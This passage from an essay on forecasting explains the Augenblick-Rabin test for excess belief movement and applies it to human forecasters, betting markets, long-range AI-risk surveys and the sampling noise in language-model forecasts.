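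Now suppose that all 100 questions concern the same fault. They ask whether an earthquake will close the port, cut the railway, empty the reservoir and so on, and each of these happens if and only if the earthquake does. The expected total movement is still 0.285, because expected values add up whether or not the questions are related. But the developer has a 99.65% chance of observing a total movement of 0.001 and a 0.35% chance of observing 81. She learns no more about the forecaster from the 100 questions than she would from one.

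Most sets of questions fall between these extremes. If excess movement has a correlation of ρ between every pair of n questions, its average across them is about as reliable as an average across n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10, and adding more questions with the same correlation would not raise the number above 10. Long-range questions about war, trade and technology may well be correlated, because a war between major powers would move forecasts on all of them.

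Following the questions for longer helps. A rational forecaster's excess movement averages zero each year regardless of what happened in earlier years, so it is uncorrelated from one year to the next, even across related questions. Ten years of forecasts about one fault therefore give ten uncorrelated observations, although in this example almost certainly nothing would happen in at least nine of those years.

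Augenblick and Rabin also show that rare jumps can mislead a statistical test. When a data set consists of very small movements, the usual normal approximation can fail badly, causing the test to reject rational forecasters. As a rule of thumb, they recommend their test only when the total movement is at least 3. With movement of 0.003 a year, thirty-year questions at 10% would take about 1,000 question-years to reach that total.

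### How accuracy changes with the horizon

There is little direct evidence on how quickly real long-range questions resolve. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviews past forecasts made at least ten years ahead to find out how far a grantmaker can rely on such forecasts. Its main finding is that the record is hard to learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, like a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with.

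Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

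The best data in the review come from Philip Tetlock's 2005 work on expert political forecasts. He compared questions about the next one or two years with longer-term ones, mostly three to five years ahead. His discrimination score measures how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts captured. Experts scored 0.027 on short-term questions and 0.021 on long-term ones, or about 16% and 13% of the variation on Tetlock's scale. Non-experts scored 0.023 and 0.021.

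By the identity, the share of variation that well-calibrated forecasts capture at a given date is the share of uncertainty that has resolved for the forecaster. If the two sets of questions were otherwise alike, these scores would imply that Tetlock's experts resolved only about 4% of the uncertainty as the horizon shortened from 3–5 years to 1–2 years, and still had 84% left to resolve. Their correct updates would then have been small until late in a question's life. The comparison is rough because Tetlock asked different questions at the two horizons. It also reflects only what these experts knew, and better forecasters might have found more evidence early on.

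A later project of Tetlock's, the Good Judgment Project, tracked forecasts on each question until it closed. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart of their accuracy against the time remaining. About 375 days before the close, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at predicting how a question would resolve. Superforecasters, whom the project had selected for their accuracy, did substantially better than chance. They were hardly more accurate at 125 days than at 375, but became almost perfect by the close. One would also expect this pattern if most of the evidence came late. However, most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, and none were made thirty years ahead. Open Philanthropy considers the chart at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer horizons.

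### How far near-term events would move forecasts for 2100

Another way to study the pace of resolution is to ask forecasters in advance how they would react to near-term events. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were concerned domain experts, with a median forecast of 25% at the start. The other eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, with a median of 0.1%. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated the question and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

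The participants estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast for 2100 would be if it happened. The researchers then assumed the martingale property to calculate what the forecast would be if the event did not happen, so the results can't be used to test that property. The results show how much each participant expected to learn, measured as the expected percentage fall in the entropy of their forecast.

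Most events would resolve very little of the uncertainty. For the median concerned participant, the most informative event was a change of mind by prominent alignment researchers, which would resolve 2.4%. A war between major powers would resolve 2.0%. For the median skeptic, the most informative event was a change of mind by superforecasters, which would resolve 1.15%. Each group thus expected to learn most from the later forecasts of people it trusted. Six events would resolve nothing for the median person in either group, including a US growth rate averaging 4% or more and a legal requirement to test AI systems before deployment.

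Participants disagreed about which events mattered, so the researchers also looked at the event that each person expected to resolve the most uncertainty. The median share resolved by that event was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. At an even pace, about 10% of the uncertainty would resolve by the end of 2030, since that is about a tenth of the way from 2023 to 2100. A single well-chosen event would therefore account for about half of that amount for the concerned group and nearly all of it for the skeptics. But each person's figure is the highest of more than thirty quick judgements, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The researchers also didn't ask how participants would react to several events together, so the percentages can't be added to get a total for 2030.

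The percentages also overstate how far the skeptics' forecasts would move in squared terms. The next table shows the two examples that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate their medians, and a third from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related study by the same institute. The last two columns are calculated from the forecasts.

| Current forecast | Probability of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of entropy resolved | Share of p(1 − p) resolved |
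|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% | 4.9% |

At a forecast of 25%, the two measures nearly agree. At 1%, the event resolves 9.3% of the entropy but only 1.4% of the variance, because entropy gives more weight to changes near zero. Variance is the relevant measure for a model trained on the Brier score, because the variance resolved equals the expected improvement in the score. The root-mean-square updates in the three rows are 9.4, 1.2 and 0.7 points.

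The last row is for an event in which AI systems prevent large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It shows the view of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening by 2030 and would have raised the forecast a hundredfold if it did. The other superforecasters considered the event more likely, and most would have reacted much less. Several skeptics in the earlier study would have made similar jumps. Their median forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI incidents with growing numbers of deaths, but they gave those incidents only about a 0.2% chance of happening. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, a skeptic at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

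McCaslin and colleagues also asked about events after 2030. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters rate them quickly. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list, while 11 concerned experts each rated a random few. The long-run question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, to which the superforecasters gave an average probability of 0.25% and the experts 16.8%.

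For the superforecasters, an average event resolving by 2030 would settle 1.2% of the entropy, and one resolving between 2050 and 2070 would settle 1.5%, a difference the researchers consider too small to be meaningful. The difference was much larger for the experts. Their most informative event for 2030 would settle 1.3%, while the absence of any aligned general AI by 2070 would settle 14.7%. If these figures are taken at face value, the experts expect a large part of their evidence to arrive late, but only four to six of them rated each question.

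Finding informative events also takes effort. The 2030 questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus's most popular AI question with a resolution date after 2030, about parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, would have settled 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A developer who picked near-term questions by popularity would probably learn even less about 2100 than these studies suggest.

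Several events together can change a forecast more than one event can. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all sixteen combinations of their four most informative events, two resolving by 2030 and two by 2050. Their average risk estimate would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did.

All these numbers describe how people expected to react. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check the expectations once the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series, collects forecasts on the extinction question and its four most informative indicators. So far the only actual updates come from seven superforecasters who gave a probability of extinction in July 2023 and again in early 2024. Five did not change their forecast, one went from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another went from 1% to 4.2%.

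The last of these updates makes up 99% of the group's squared movement. At an even pace, a forecaster at 1% would expect a squared movement of about 0.00009 over those eight months, and this one's was 0.001, about twelve times as much. One such update among seven doesn't prove a mistake, since a correct forecaster near zero should occasionally make a large one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the update may have come from events in the intervening months or from thinking through the sixteen scenarios. If the scenarios caused it, the forecaster moved without learning anything new about the world.

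## Tests for excess movement in human forecasts and prediction markets

A single forecast path, such as the superforecaster's move from 1% to 4.2%, rarely shows whether a forecaster updates correctly. With forecasts on many questions, a researcher can use a statistical test that Augenblick and Rabin based on their identity to check whether movement matches resolved uncertainty on average.

### Computing the statistic

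Abigail updated the probability of a Republican win three times, from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then to 44%. For each update, the researcher squares the change in probability to get the movement, then subtracts the uncertainty that the update resolved.

| Update | Movement | Resolved uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% → 54% | 0.0361 | −0.0209 | 0.0570 |
| 54% → 78% | 0.0576 | 0.0768 | −0.0192 |
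| 78% → 44% | 0.1156 | −0.0748 | 0.1904 |
| Average | 0.0698 | −0.0063 | 0.0761 |

The test statistic, Z, is the average excess movement divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. Abigail's standard error is 0.087/√3, or 0.050, so her Z is 1.5. In a large sample of rational updates, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, so a value outside that range is evidence against rational updating. Abigail's Z is inside the range, but three updates are too few for the result to mean much.

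A large Z means that excess movement is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the excess. Augenblick and Rabin measure the size with normalized excess movement, which is the average movement divided by the average resolved uncertainty. A value of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the resolved uncertainty can account for, whether the forecasts are a minute or a year apart. The averaging has to come before the division because the ratio for a single update does not have an expected value of 1, even for a rational forecaster.

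Abigail has no meaningful ratio yet, since she is less certain than when she started. After the election, the researcher can add the outcome as her last forecast. Her total movement will then be 0.52 if the Republicans win and 0.40 if they lose, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.23, so her ratio will be 2.3 or 1.8.

A positive result means that forecasts tend to return towards 50%, and a negative one that they tend to move away from it.

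### Which errors raise the statistic and which lower it

Augenblick and Rabin study four common biases using a modified version of Bayes' rule. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, which for a forecast p are p/(1 − p):

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. In the strain survey, it is 3 for a report of high strain and 1/3 for a report of low strain. A rational forecaster has α = β = 1. A forecaster overreacts to new evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior belief, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If α is above 1, she gives it too much weight, which is a form of confirmation bias.

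The next table applies the formula to the strain survey, starting from a correct forecast of 10%. As before, high strain has a probability of 30%.

| Forecaster | After high strain | After low strain | Average forecast afterwards | Expected movement | Expected resolved uncertainty | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 25% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 50% | 1.2% | 15.9% | 0.0534 | 0.0066 | 0.0468 |
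| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 16.1% | 6.0% | 9.1% | 0.0022 | 0.0097 | −0.0075 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 50% | 10% | 22% | 0.0480 | −0.0480 | 0.0960 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 3.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.0077 | 0.0768 | −0.0691 |

The overreacting forecaster moves too far in both directions, but a forecast of 10% has much more room to rise than to fall. Her errors are therefore larger after high strain, and her average forecast rises. The forecaster with base-rate neglect treats her 10% as if it were 25%, which is closer to 50%. The forecaster with confirmation bias treats it as if it were 1.2%, so her forecast of an earthquake falls even after a report of high strain.

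Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single signal produces the same signs from any correct starting forecast other than 50%. The proof is harder for a long series of signals, because errors in earlier forecasts carry over into later ones. For overreaction and underreaction, the signs still hold at every stage when the starting forecast is 50% and correct. For the other two biases, Augenblick and Rabin can prove this only when the bias is strong.

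They also simulate forecasters who start at 50% and see twenty signals, each right 75% of the time, before learning the answer. Normalized excess movement is almost equal to β when β is between 0.75 and 1.25. Base-rate neglect has a much larger effect, raising normalized excess movement to 1.14 when α is 0.95, 1.66 when it is 0.85 and 2.44 when it is 0.75. A forecaster who consistently underweights old evidence never settles on an answer, so her forecasts keep moving. Confirmation bias has a weak effect, with normalized excess movement staying between 0.87 and 0.92 as α goes from 1.05 to 1.25.

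A ratio above 1 could therefore come from overreaction or from base-rate neglect. Overreaction makes a forecaster too certain. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that neglecting the prior can also cause overreaction to new information, but that it leaves beliefs too moderate on average. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how far a rational forecaster would have moved on the same evidence.

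### How it compares with other tests

The most familiar check on a forecaster is calibration, which tests whether, for example, about 25% of the events she gives a 25% chance happen. Calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, so it can miss errors in how she updates from one forecast to the next. Suppose geologists repeat the strain survey every year, each time independently, and the forecaster remembers only the latest report. She says 25% after high strain and 3.6% after low strain. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but she will keep switching between them as long as the surveys continue. After six surveys, her expected movement already exceeds the 0.09 that a rational forecaster expects over the question's entire life.

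Economists more often test for autocorrelation, which means they check whether an update tends to continue or reverse the previous one. To do this, they must choose a time step. If a forecaster overreacts in January and corrects herself in February, a test on monthly forecasts will find the reversal, but it may miss the reversal if the correction takes anywhere from a week to a year. Excess movement measures the return to a fixed point, 50%, so the timing of the return doesn't matter.

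Augenblick and Rabin compare the tests on simulated questions. Forecasters start each question at 50% and see 100 signals, each right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of simulated samples of 100 questions in which each test rejected rational updating. A test with no power would reject it in about 5% of samples. The last column is for a simple test of whether the average update is zero.

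| Forecaster's error | Excess movement | Autocorrelation with the previous update | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The excess-movement test does best on all four biases, though its inventors had these errors in mind. It has low power in small samples, and with ten questions it detects the first three biases only 9% to 13% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin expect an autocorrelation test to do better when people overreact and quickly correct themselves.

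Neither test is good at detecting a wrong starting forecast in these simulations, but the average update often reveals it. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the tests' insensitivity to the starting forecast may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than bad priors. However, the advantage disappears on long-range questions that all start at 10%. Excess movement equals (2p − 1) times the fall in the forecast, so for a first update from 10% it is 0.8 times the update. Testing excess movement then gives the same Z as testing the average update. On such questions, positive excess movement means only that forecasts rose on average, which could happen because forecasters overreacted or because the events were more likely than they thought.

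### How many forecasts the test needs

Augenblick and Rabin chose their minimum total movement of 3 after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of rational updates. They drew 1,000 samples from each mixture and counted how often the test wrongly rejected them. Once samples had a total movement of 3, the false rejection rate was below 10% for 97% of the mixtures, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Requiring more movement brought little improvement.

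Thirty-year questions forecast at 10% need about 1,000 independent question-years to meet the rule, and those at 1% need about 9,000. If a researcher followed each question until it resolved, about 34 questions at 10% would be enough.

Meeting the rule makes the normal approximation reasonable, but a researcher needs far more data to detect a modest error. For a rational forecaster at 10%, the standard deviation of a year's excess movement is 0.8 times the root-mean-square update, or about 0.044, whether the evidence arrives steadily or in rare jumps. Averaging over 1,000 independent question-years gives a standard error of 0.0014, nearly half the expected movement of 0.003. If a forecaster moves 20% more than her resolved uncertainty warrants, her expected excess movement is 0.0006 a year, which would reach two standard errors only after about 21,000 question-years. Nobody could collect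 that much data from one person, so the evidence on human forecasters comes from shorter questions.

### Geopolitical forecasters and a baseball algorithm

The figures here come from Augenblick and Rabin's working paper, which reports results for three data sets. The journal version, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021), also covers individuals, an algorithm and a market.

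| Data | Updates come from | Normalized excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasts, 2011–2014 | 3,408 volunteers, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball probabilities, 2006–2010 | One algorithm, 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Betfair sports bets, 2006–2014 | Market prices, 286,257 events | 1.046 |

The geopolitical forecasts come from a competition whose organizers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers and alumni associations. The organizers let forecasters choose their questions and encouraged them to update whenever they liked. They paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. On average, each forecaster made 119 assessments on 55 events. Because many people reacted to the same news, Augenblick and Rabin calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within each event as well as within each person.

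The average update reduced uncertainty by 0.0683 but had a movement of about 0.082, which is 20% too much. The excess of 0.0137 is more than four standard errors above zero, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. Random noise in the reported numbers would also increase movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess.

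These figures include a final jump to the actual outcome, which the researchers added because most forecasters did not record one. Without it, average excess movement falls to 0.0098, but average resolved uncertainty falls even more, to 0.0311, so the ratio rises to 1.32. This ratio is more relevant to long-range forecasts, because a developer who follows a question about 2056 for a year or two will usually see only updates made before it resolves. But even without the final jump, the root-mean-square update in these data is about 20 percentage points, far larger than anyone should expect in a month on a thirty-year question.

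Forecasters with high excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have it in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more assessments than average. Rational forecasters would show no such correlation.

FanGraphs is a baseball website that estimates each team's probability of winning after every play. It finds games from roughly the past ten years that were in a similar situation and reports how often the team in that position won. In one game in 2008, a home run that tied the score raised the San Diego Padres' probability of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%.

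The average movement per play was about 0.003, roughly the same as the expected movement over a year on the earthquake question. Augenblick and Rabin had 926,083 updates, about 79 per game, which was enough to put their ratio of 0.931 more than nine standard errors below 1. If standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, about 42,000 updates would have put a 7% shortfall two standard errors from zero.

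A sensible algorithm could fail for several reasons. Baseball may have changed. If teams with a certain lead won 90% of the time in the past but now always win, the algorithm will underestimate their chances, and its probabilities will drift towards certainty more than they should. Some situations may also be rare, so estimates based on a few past games jump around by chance. Or the algorithm may ignore relevant information from earlier in the game. Suppose a team that leads 2–0 always wins, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time. If the algorithm uses only the current score, a team that goes from 2–0 to 2–1 will drop from 100% to 75%, even though its earlier lead showed that it would win. Augenblick and Rabin don't establish which of these happened. A change in baseball fits best, because noisy estimates and ignoring earlier scores would produce too much movement, and FanGraphs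 had too little.

### When a price can stand in for a probability

Few people record their probabilities over time, but betting markets record prices constantly. If a contract that pays one dollar when a team wins trades at 60 cents, the price seems to imply a 60% probability that the team wins. Any test on market data is therefore a joint test of whether prices are probabilities and whether those probabilities are rational.

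One reason prices and probabilities can differ is that a dollar may be worth more to traders in one outcome than in the other. Imagine a contract that pays a dollar if the earthquake strikes. People in the region would need money much more after an earthquake, so they would pay more than 10 cents for a 10% chance of it. If a dollar is worth φ times as much to a trader when the event happens, and she ignores interest, she will pay

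q = φp / (φp + 1 − p)

for the contract. With φ = 2 and p = 10%, the price is about 18 cents. Finance researchers call q a risk-neutral probability, because it is the probability a trader would have to hold to pay that price if she didn't care about risk.

Risk-neutral probabilities need not form a martingale under the true probabilities, even if traders are rational. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 18 cents but pays out only 10% of the time, its price must fall by about 8 cents on average before it resolves. If the outcome is revealed all at once, the expected movement (the squared price change) is 0.097, while the uncertainty implied by the price is 0.149. The ratio is 0.65, so the traders seem to move too little. If the true probability were 60%, the same traders would set a price of 75 cents, and the ratio would be 1.4, so they would seem to move too much.

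In a companion project, Augenblick and Eben Lazarus apply the movement test to risk-neutral probabilities inferred from asset prices. If φ stays constant, the expected gap between movement and resolved uncertainty is at most the price's total expected drift, |q − p|, which is 0.082 for the contract at 18 cents. (Each step adds the drift multiplied by 2q − 1, which is never more than 1 in size, and with a constant φ the drift is always in the same direction.) A researcher willing to assume that a dollar is worth at most, say, three times as much in one outcome as in the other can therefore work out how much excess movement rational traders could produce. Movement beyond that must come from errors, trading noise or changes in φ.

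The correction matters little for sports. Few traders need money more when Denver loses than when it wins, so Augenblick and Rabin find it reasonably plausible to treat sports prices as probabilities. The correction matters much more for a contract on a stock market crash or a war. A price on human extinction would be useless because nobody could collect the winnings.

Traders also have limited capital, and money in a long-term bet can't earn interest elsewhere unless the exchange pays it. Someone who could earn 4% a year would pay only about 31 cents today for a guaranteed dollar in 2056, and about 3 cents for a 10% chance of one. The price would tend to rise by 4% a year even if the forecast never changed. This drift is negligible in a market on a football match, but on a thirty-year question it could easily be larger than the price movement caused by real news.

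Finally, prices fluctuate as trades take place, particularly small ones, which adds movement even when traders' beliefs don't change. To reduce this in the Betfair data, Augenblick and Rabin keep only the first trade in each minute. They use bets on the winner made during the game, which leaves over 7 million prices.

The resulting ratio of 1.046 is close to 1, but the sample is so large that the difference is almost twenty standard errors. Excluding trades smaller than 1% of the average size lowers the ratio to 1.012. With that exclusion, the ratios for individual sports are 0.99 for basketball, 1.01 for soccer, 1.02 for baseball, 1.04 for hockey and 1.16 for American football. Raising the cutoff to 10% lowers the American football ratio to 1.07, which suggests that small trades account for part of its excess.

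The market showed less excess movement than the volunteers, and Augenblick and Rabin wonder whether combining many people's views reduces it. This comparison can't show that, because the volunteers forecast world politics over weeks and months with no money at stake, while the bettors had money on a game they were watching. The Betfair data also end in 2014, before newer markets such as Polymarket opened.

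Economists tested prices for excess movement long before this. In 1981, Robert Shiller found that stock prices varied more than dividends could explain, and Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter published related tests the same year. Those tests depend on a model of how prices should relate to dividends, whereas the movement test checks whether a sequence of probabilities is internally consistent.

### Overreaction to weak evidence

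An overall ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel. Betfair prices moved too much early in games and too little late, and the two errors nearly balanced. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler attribute this pattern to differences in the strength of the evidence. They argue that people usually know which direction to update in but only roughly how far. People who are unsure how strong a piece of news is treat it as closer to average strength than it really is, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

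Previous experiments mostly found underreaction, but they used strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of 21 papers with about 500 experimental treatments, in which every single symmetric signal was right at least 60% of the time. In 2021, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online for an experiment that included much weaker signals. Participants knew the composition of two decks, one with mostly spades and one with mostly diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and drew a card, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. In some rounds the decks were almost identical, so the card revealed very little, while in others the card's suit indicated the correct deck 95% of the time.

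The researchers measure the strength S of a signal as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A rational person's log odds change by exactly S. On average, participants reacted as if the strength were about

0.88 × S^0.76.

By this formula, people say about 56.5% after seeing a card that is right 55% of the time, and about 83% after seeing one that is right 90% of the time. They overreact to cards that are right less than 64% of the time and underreact to cards that are right more often. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were.

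In a second experiment, with 500 new participants in 2024, the starting probability was one half, one third or one quarter. The pattern was the same, and the switch came at 68%. Participants also gave slightly too little weight to the starting probability, but correcting for this hardly changed the results. In both experiments, the effect was smaller in later rounds and among people whose answers varied less, as one would expect if the effect comes from uncertainty about how strong the signals are.

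Card problems resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also gave 500 basketball fans descriptions of an imaginary game. Fans learned the score, the time left and each team's probability of winning, then updated that probability after each of four possessions. A basket matters much more near the end of a game, when the other team has little time to respond. The researchers took the correct probabilities from a calculator based on past games. Fans reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have to first-quarter events, and less than two-thirds as strongly as they should have to fourth-quarter events.

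Most news about the distant future is weak, so the card formula can be used to estimate roughly how large the problem could be. Suppose people followed the earthquake question at an even pace and reacted to news as participants reacted to cards. If the news arrived once a year, they would update by about the right amount. Each update would be about a third too large if the news arrived monthly, and about twice as large as it should be if it arrived daily, which would make the squared update about four times as large. Checking the news more often would therefore make their forecasts less accurate, whereas a rational forecaster's expected movement doesn't depend on how often she checks.

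This extrapolation is rough, because participants who saw several cards reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength, which would offset some of the effect. Augenblick and colleagues also expect exceptions to their theory when people ignore very weak evidence or don't know which way it points. They cite a 2014 paper by Stefano Giglio and Kelly Shue that documents underreaction to the passage of time. The same mistake on the earthquake question would be to leave the forecast at 10% after each quiet year, when it should fall by about 0.3 points.

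### Excess movement by time to resolution

Researchers can't measure the strength of each piece of news in real markets, so Augenblick and colleagues use the time left until resolution as a proxy. Today's news usually reveals little about where the stock market will be in three months, but a lot about where it will be tomorrow. Their theory therefore predicts too much movement far from resolution and too little close to it.

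Augenblick and colleagues test this on two sets of prices. One comes from more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. The other contains over 4 million prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from about 5,500 trading days and covering 955 expiry dates. An option pays an amount that depends on the index's level on the expiry date, so the prices of many options together imply a risk-neutral probability for each range of levels.

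Both markets show the predicted pattern. In the options data, very little uncertainty resolves each day until a few weeks before expiry, yet the implied probabilities keep moving back and forth. In the last two weeks, movement is no greater than resolved uncertainty and is sometimes smaller. Total movement over an option's life is still too high. Sports bets show the same pattern within a few hours, with too much movement early in the game and too little near the end.

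To test the pattern, the researchers group prices by time to resolution and fit a line that predicts average movement from average resolved uncertainty. Rational updating implies a line through zero with a slope of 1. In both markets, the slope is significantly below 1 and the intercept is significantly above zero, which means that prices move even when almost no uncertainty is being resolved.

When resolution is distant, even a small amount of unwarranted movement can be large relative to the correct amount. Suppose overreaction adds 0.00001 to the expected movement of a 10% forecast each day. If the uncertainty resolves evenly over thirty days, correct movement is 0.003 a day, and overreaction increases it by about a third of one percent. If it resolves evenly over thirty years, correct movement is about 0.000008 a day, and overreaction more than doubles it.

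The options evidence covers horizons of months, and risk makes it harder to interpret. Most investors value a dollar more after a crash, and how much more may change from week to week, which would move option prices even if beliefs stayed the same. Augenblick and colleagues put more weight on the agreement between settings. Risk premiums don't affect the card players and should barely affect sports bettors, yet both groups overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A single year may bring less news about an outcome decades away than one play brings about a baseball game, and none of these settings shows how people update over such long horizons.

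## Reporting noise and the updates of language models

A language model asked the same question twice on the same day may answer 10% the first time and 14% the second, even though no news has arrived in between. This reporting noise adds movement to the forecasts without resolving any uncertainty, so a model with rational beliefs can appear to overreact.

### What random error adds

Let p be the model's underlying forecast today, meaning the average answer it would give if asked many times. The forecast it states is p + e, where e is a random error. At the next date, the underlying forecast is p′ and the stated one is p′ + e′. Suppose the errors average zero, have variance s², and are unrelated to each other and to the underlying forecasts. The stated update is

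(p′ − p) + (e′ − e).

Squaring this gives the true squared update, plus e² and e′², plus products that average zero. Each squared error averages s², so the expected movement in one step is

true expected movement + 2s².

Noise also lowers the stated uncertainty, (p + e)(1 − p − e), by s² on average. When both forecasts are noisy, this lowers the uncertainty equally at both dates, so the resolved uncertainty stays the same and the 2s² that noise adds to movement is all excess. In the last step before resolution, noise adds only s² to movement because the known outcome has no noise. But it also lowers the resolved uncertainty by s², so the excess is still 2s².

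A stated forecast that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. In the data, this looks the same as overreaction followed by correction.

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so 2s² equals 0.0018. The table shows how this error affects the earthquake question if the question's uncertainty resolves at an even pace.

| Time between forecasts | Correct expected movement | Expected movement with noise | Normalized excess movement |
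|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.000008 | 0.0018 | 220 |
| A month | 0.00025 | 0.0021 | 8.2 |
| A year | 0.003 | 0.0048 | 1.6 |
| Ten years | 0.03 | 0.032 | 1.06 |

A developer who asked the question every day for a year would record a movement of about 0.66 from noise alone, seven times what a rational forecaster expects over the question's thirty years.

Augenblick and Rabin find that reasonably small errors in reported forecasts have little effect on their test, while very large ones can bias its result upward substantially. They suggest treating errors that large as a flaw to detect rather than as noise to remove. This is reasonable for someone who relies on a single answer, because large random errors make a forecast bad whatever their cause. A developer still needs to know the cause, because averaging several answers reduces noise but doesn't correct a model that updates wrongly on new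 information.

### Averaging answers and spacing them out

If the model answers k times at each date and the developer averages the answers, the variance of the error falls to s²/k. With a 3-point error, reducing the added movement to a tenth of the correct yearly movement takes six answers at each date for yearly forecasts, 72 for monthly forecasts, and about 2,200 for daily forecasts.

The developer can also compare forecasts that are further apart in time. A rational forecaster's expected movement over a year is the same however many times she reports, but noise adds 2s² for every step. With about 365 answers a year, noise adds 0.66 to the year's movement if the developer collects one answer a day, but only 0.00001 if the developer collects half of them at the start of the year and half at the end, and averages each half.

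Comparing forecasts made months apart can hide a model's mistakes as well as noise. If the model overreacts in March and corrects itself in April, a comparison of its January and December forecasts will miss both moves.

A third option is to measure the noise and subtract it. The expected squared difference between two answers on the same day is 2s², which is exactly what noise adds to a step. This works well unless the noise is much larger than the true movement. For daily forecasts of the earthquake, the developer would be looking for a movement of 0.000008 under noise of 0.0018. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she would need nearly 400,000 same-day pairs to estimate the noise to within half of that movement.

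None of these methods removes an error that all the answers share. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which had four models evaluate business ventures ten times each, splits a model's prediction error into a bias that is stable across runs and noise that varies with sampling. It reports that repeated runs of the same model are highly correlated, so combining them adds little information. A stable bias does not distort a movement test while a question is open, since a model that is always 5 points too high makes the same updates as a correct one. But if the bias changes, for example because the developer switches to a new version of the model, the change would look like an update, and it could affect every question at once.

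Removing the randomness from the model's text generation doesn't help either, because the answer could still jump for no good reason when a new date or an irrelevant article changes the prompt. Yet the same-day test would find no noise, because the same prompt would always get the same answer.

### How much models vary

The 3 points were an assumption. Few studies report how much a model's forecasts vary from run to run, but this can be estimated from the benefit of averaging. Noise with variance s² adds s² to a forecast's expected Brier score, and averaging k answers reduces that addition to s²/k, so s² can be calculated from the improvement in the score.

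*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-5.1, using the search service Perplexity, with the average of ten independent runs. Averaging lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If the first figure comes from single runs, the random error in a run has a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. Part of this error may reflect different search results rather than different readings of the same articles. The model also estimated the probability that each event would not happen, which should equal 100% minus the probability that it would. Averaging reduced the squared error on this check by 76%. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, the reduction would have been 90%, so about 85% of the inconsistency was noise.

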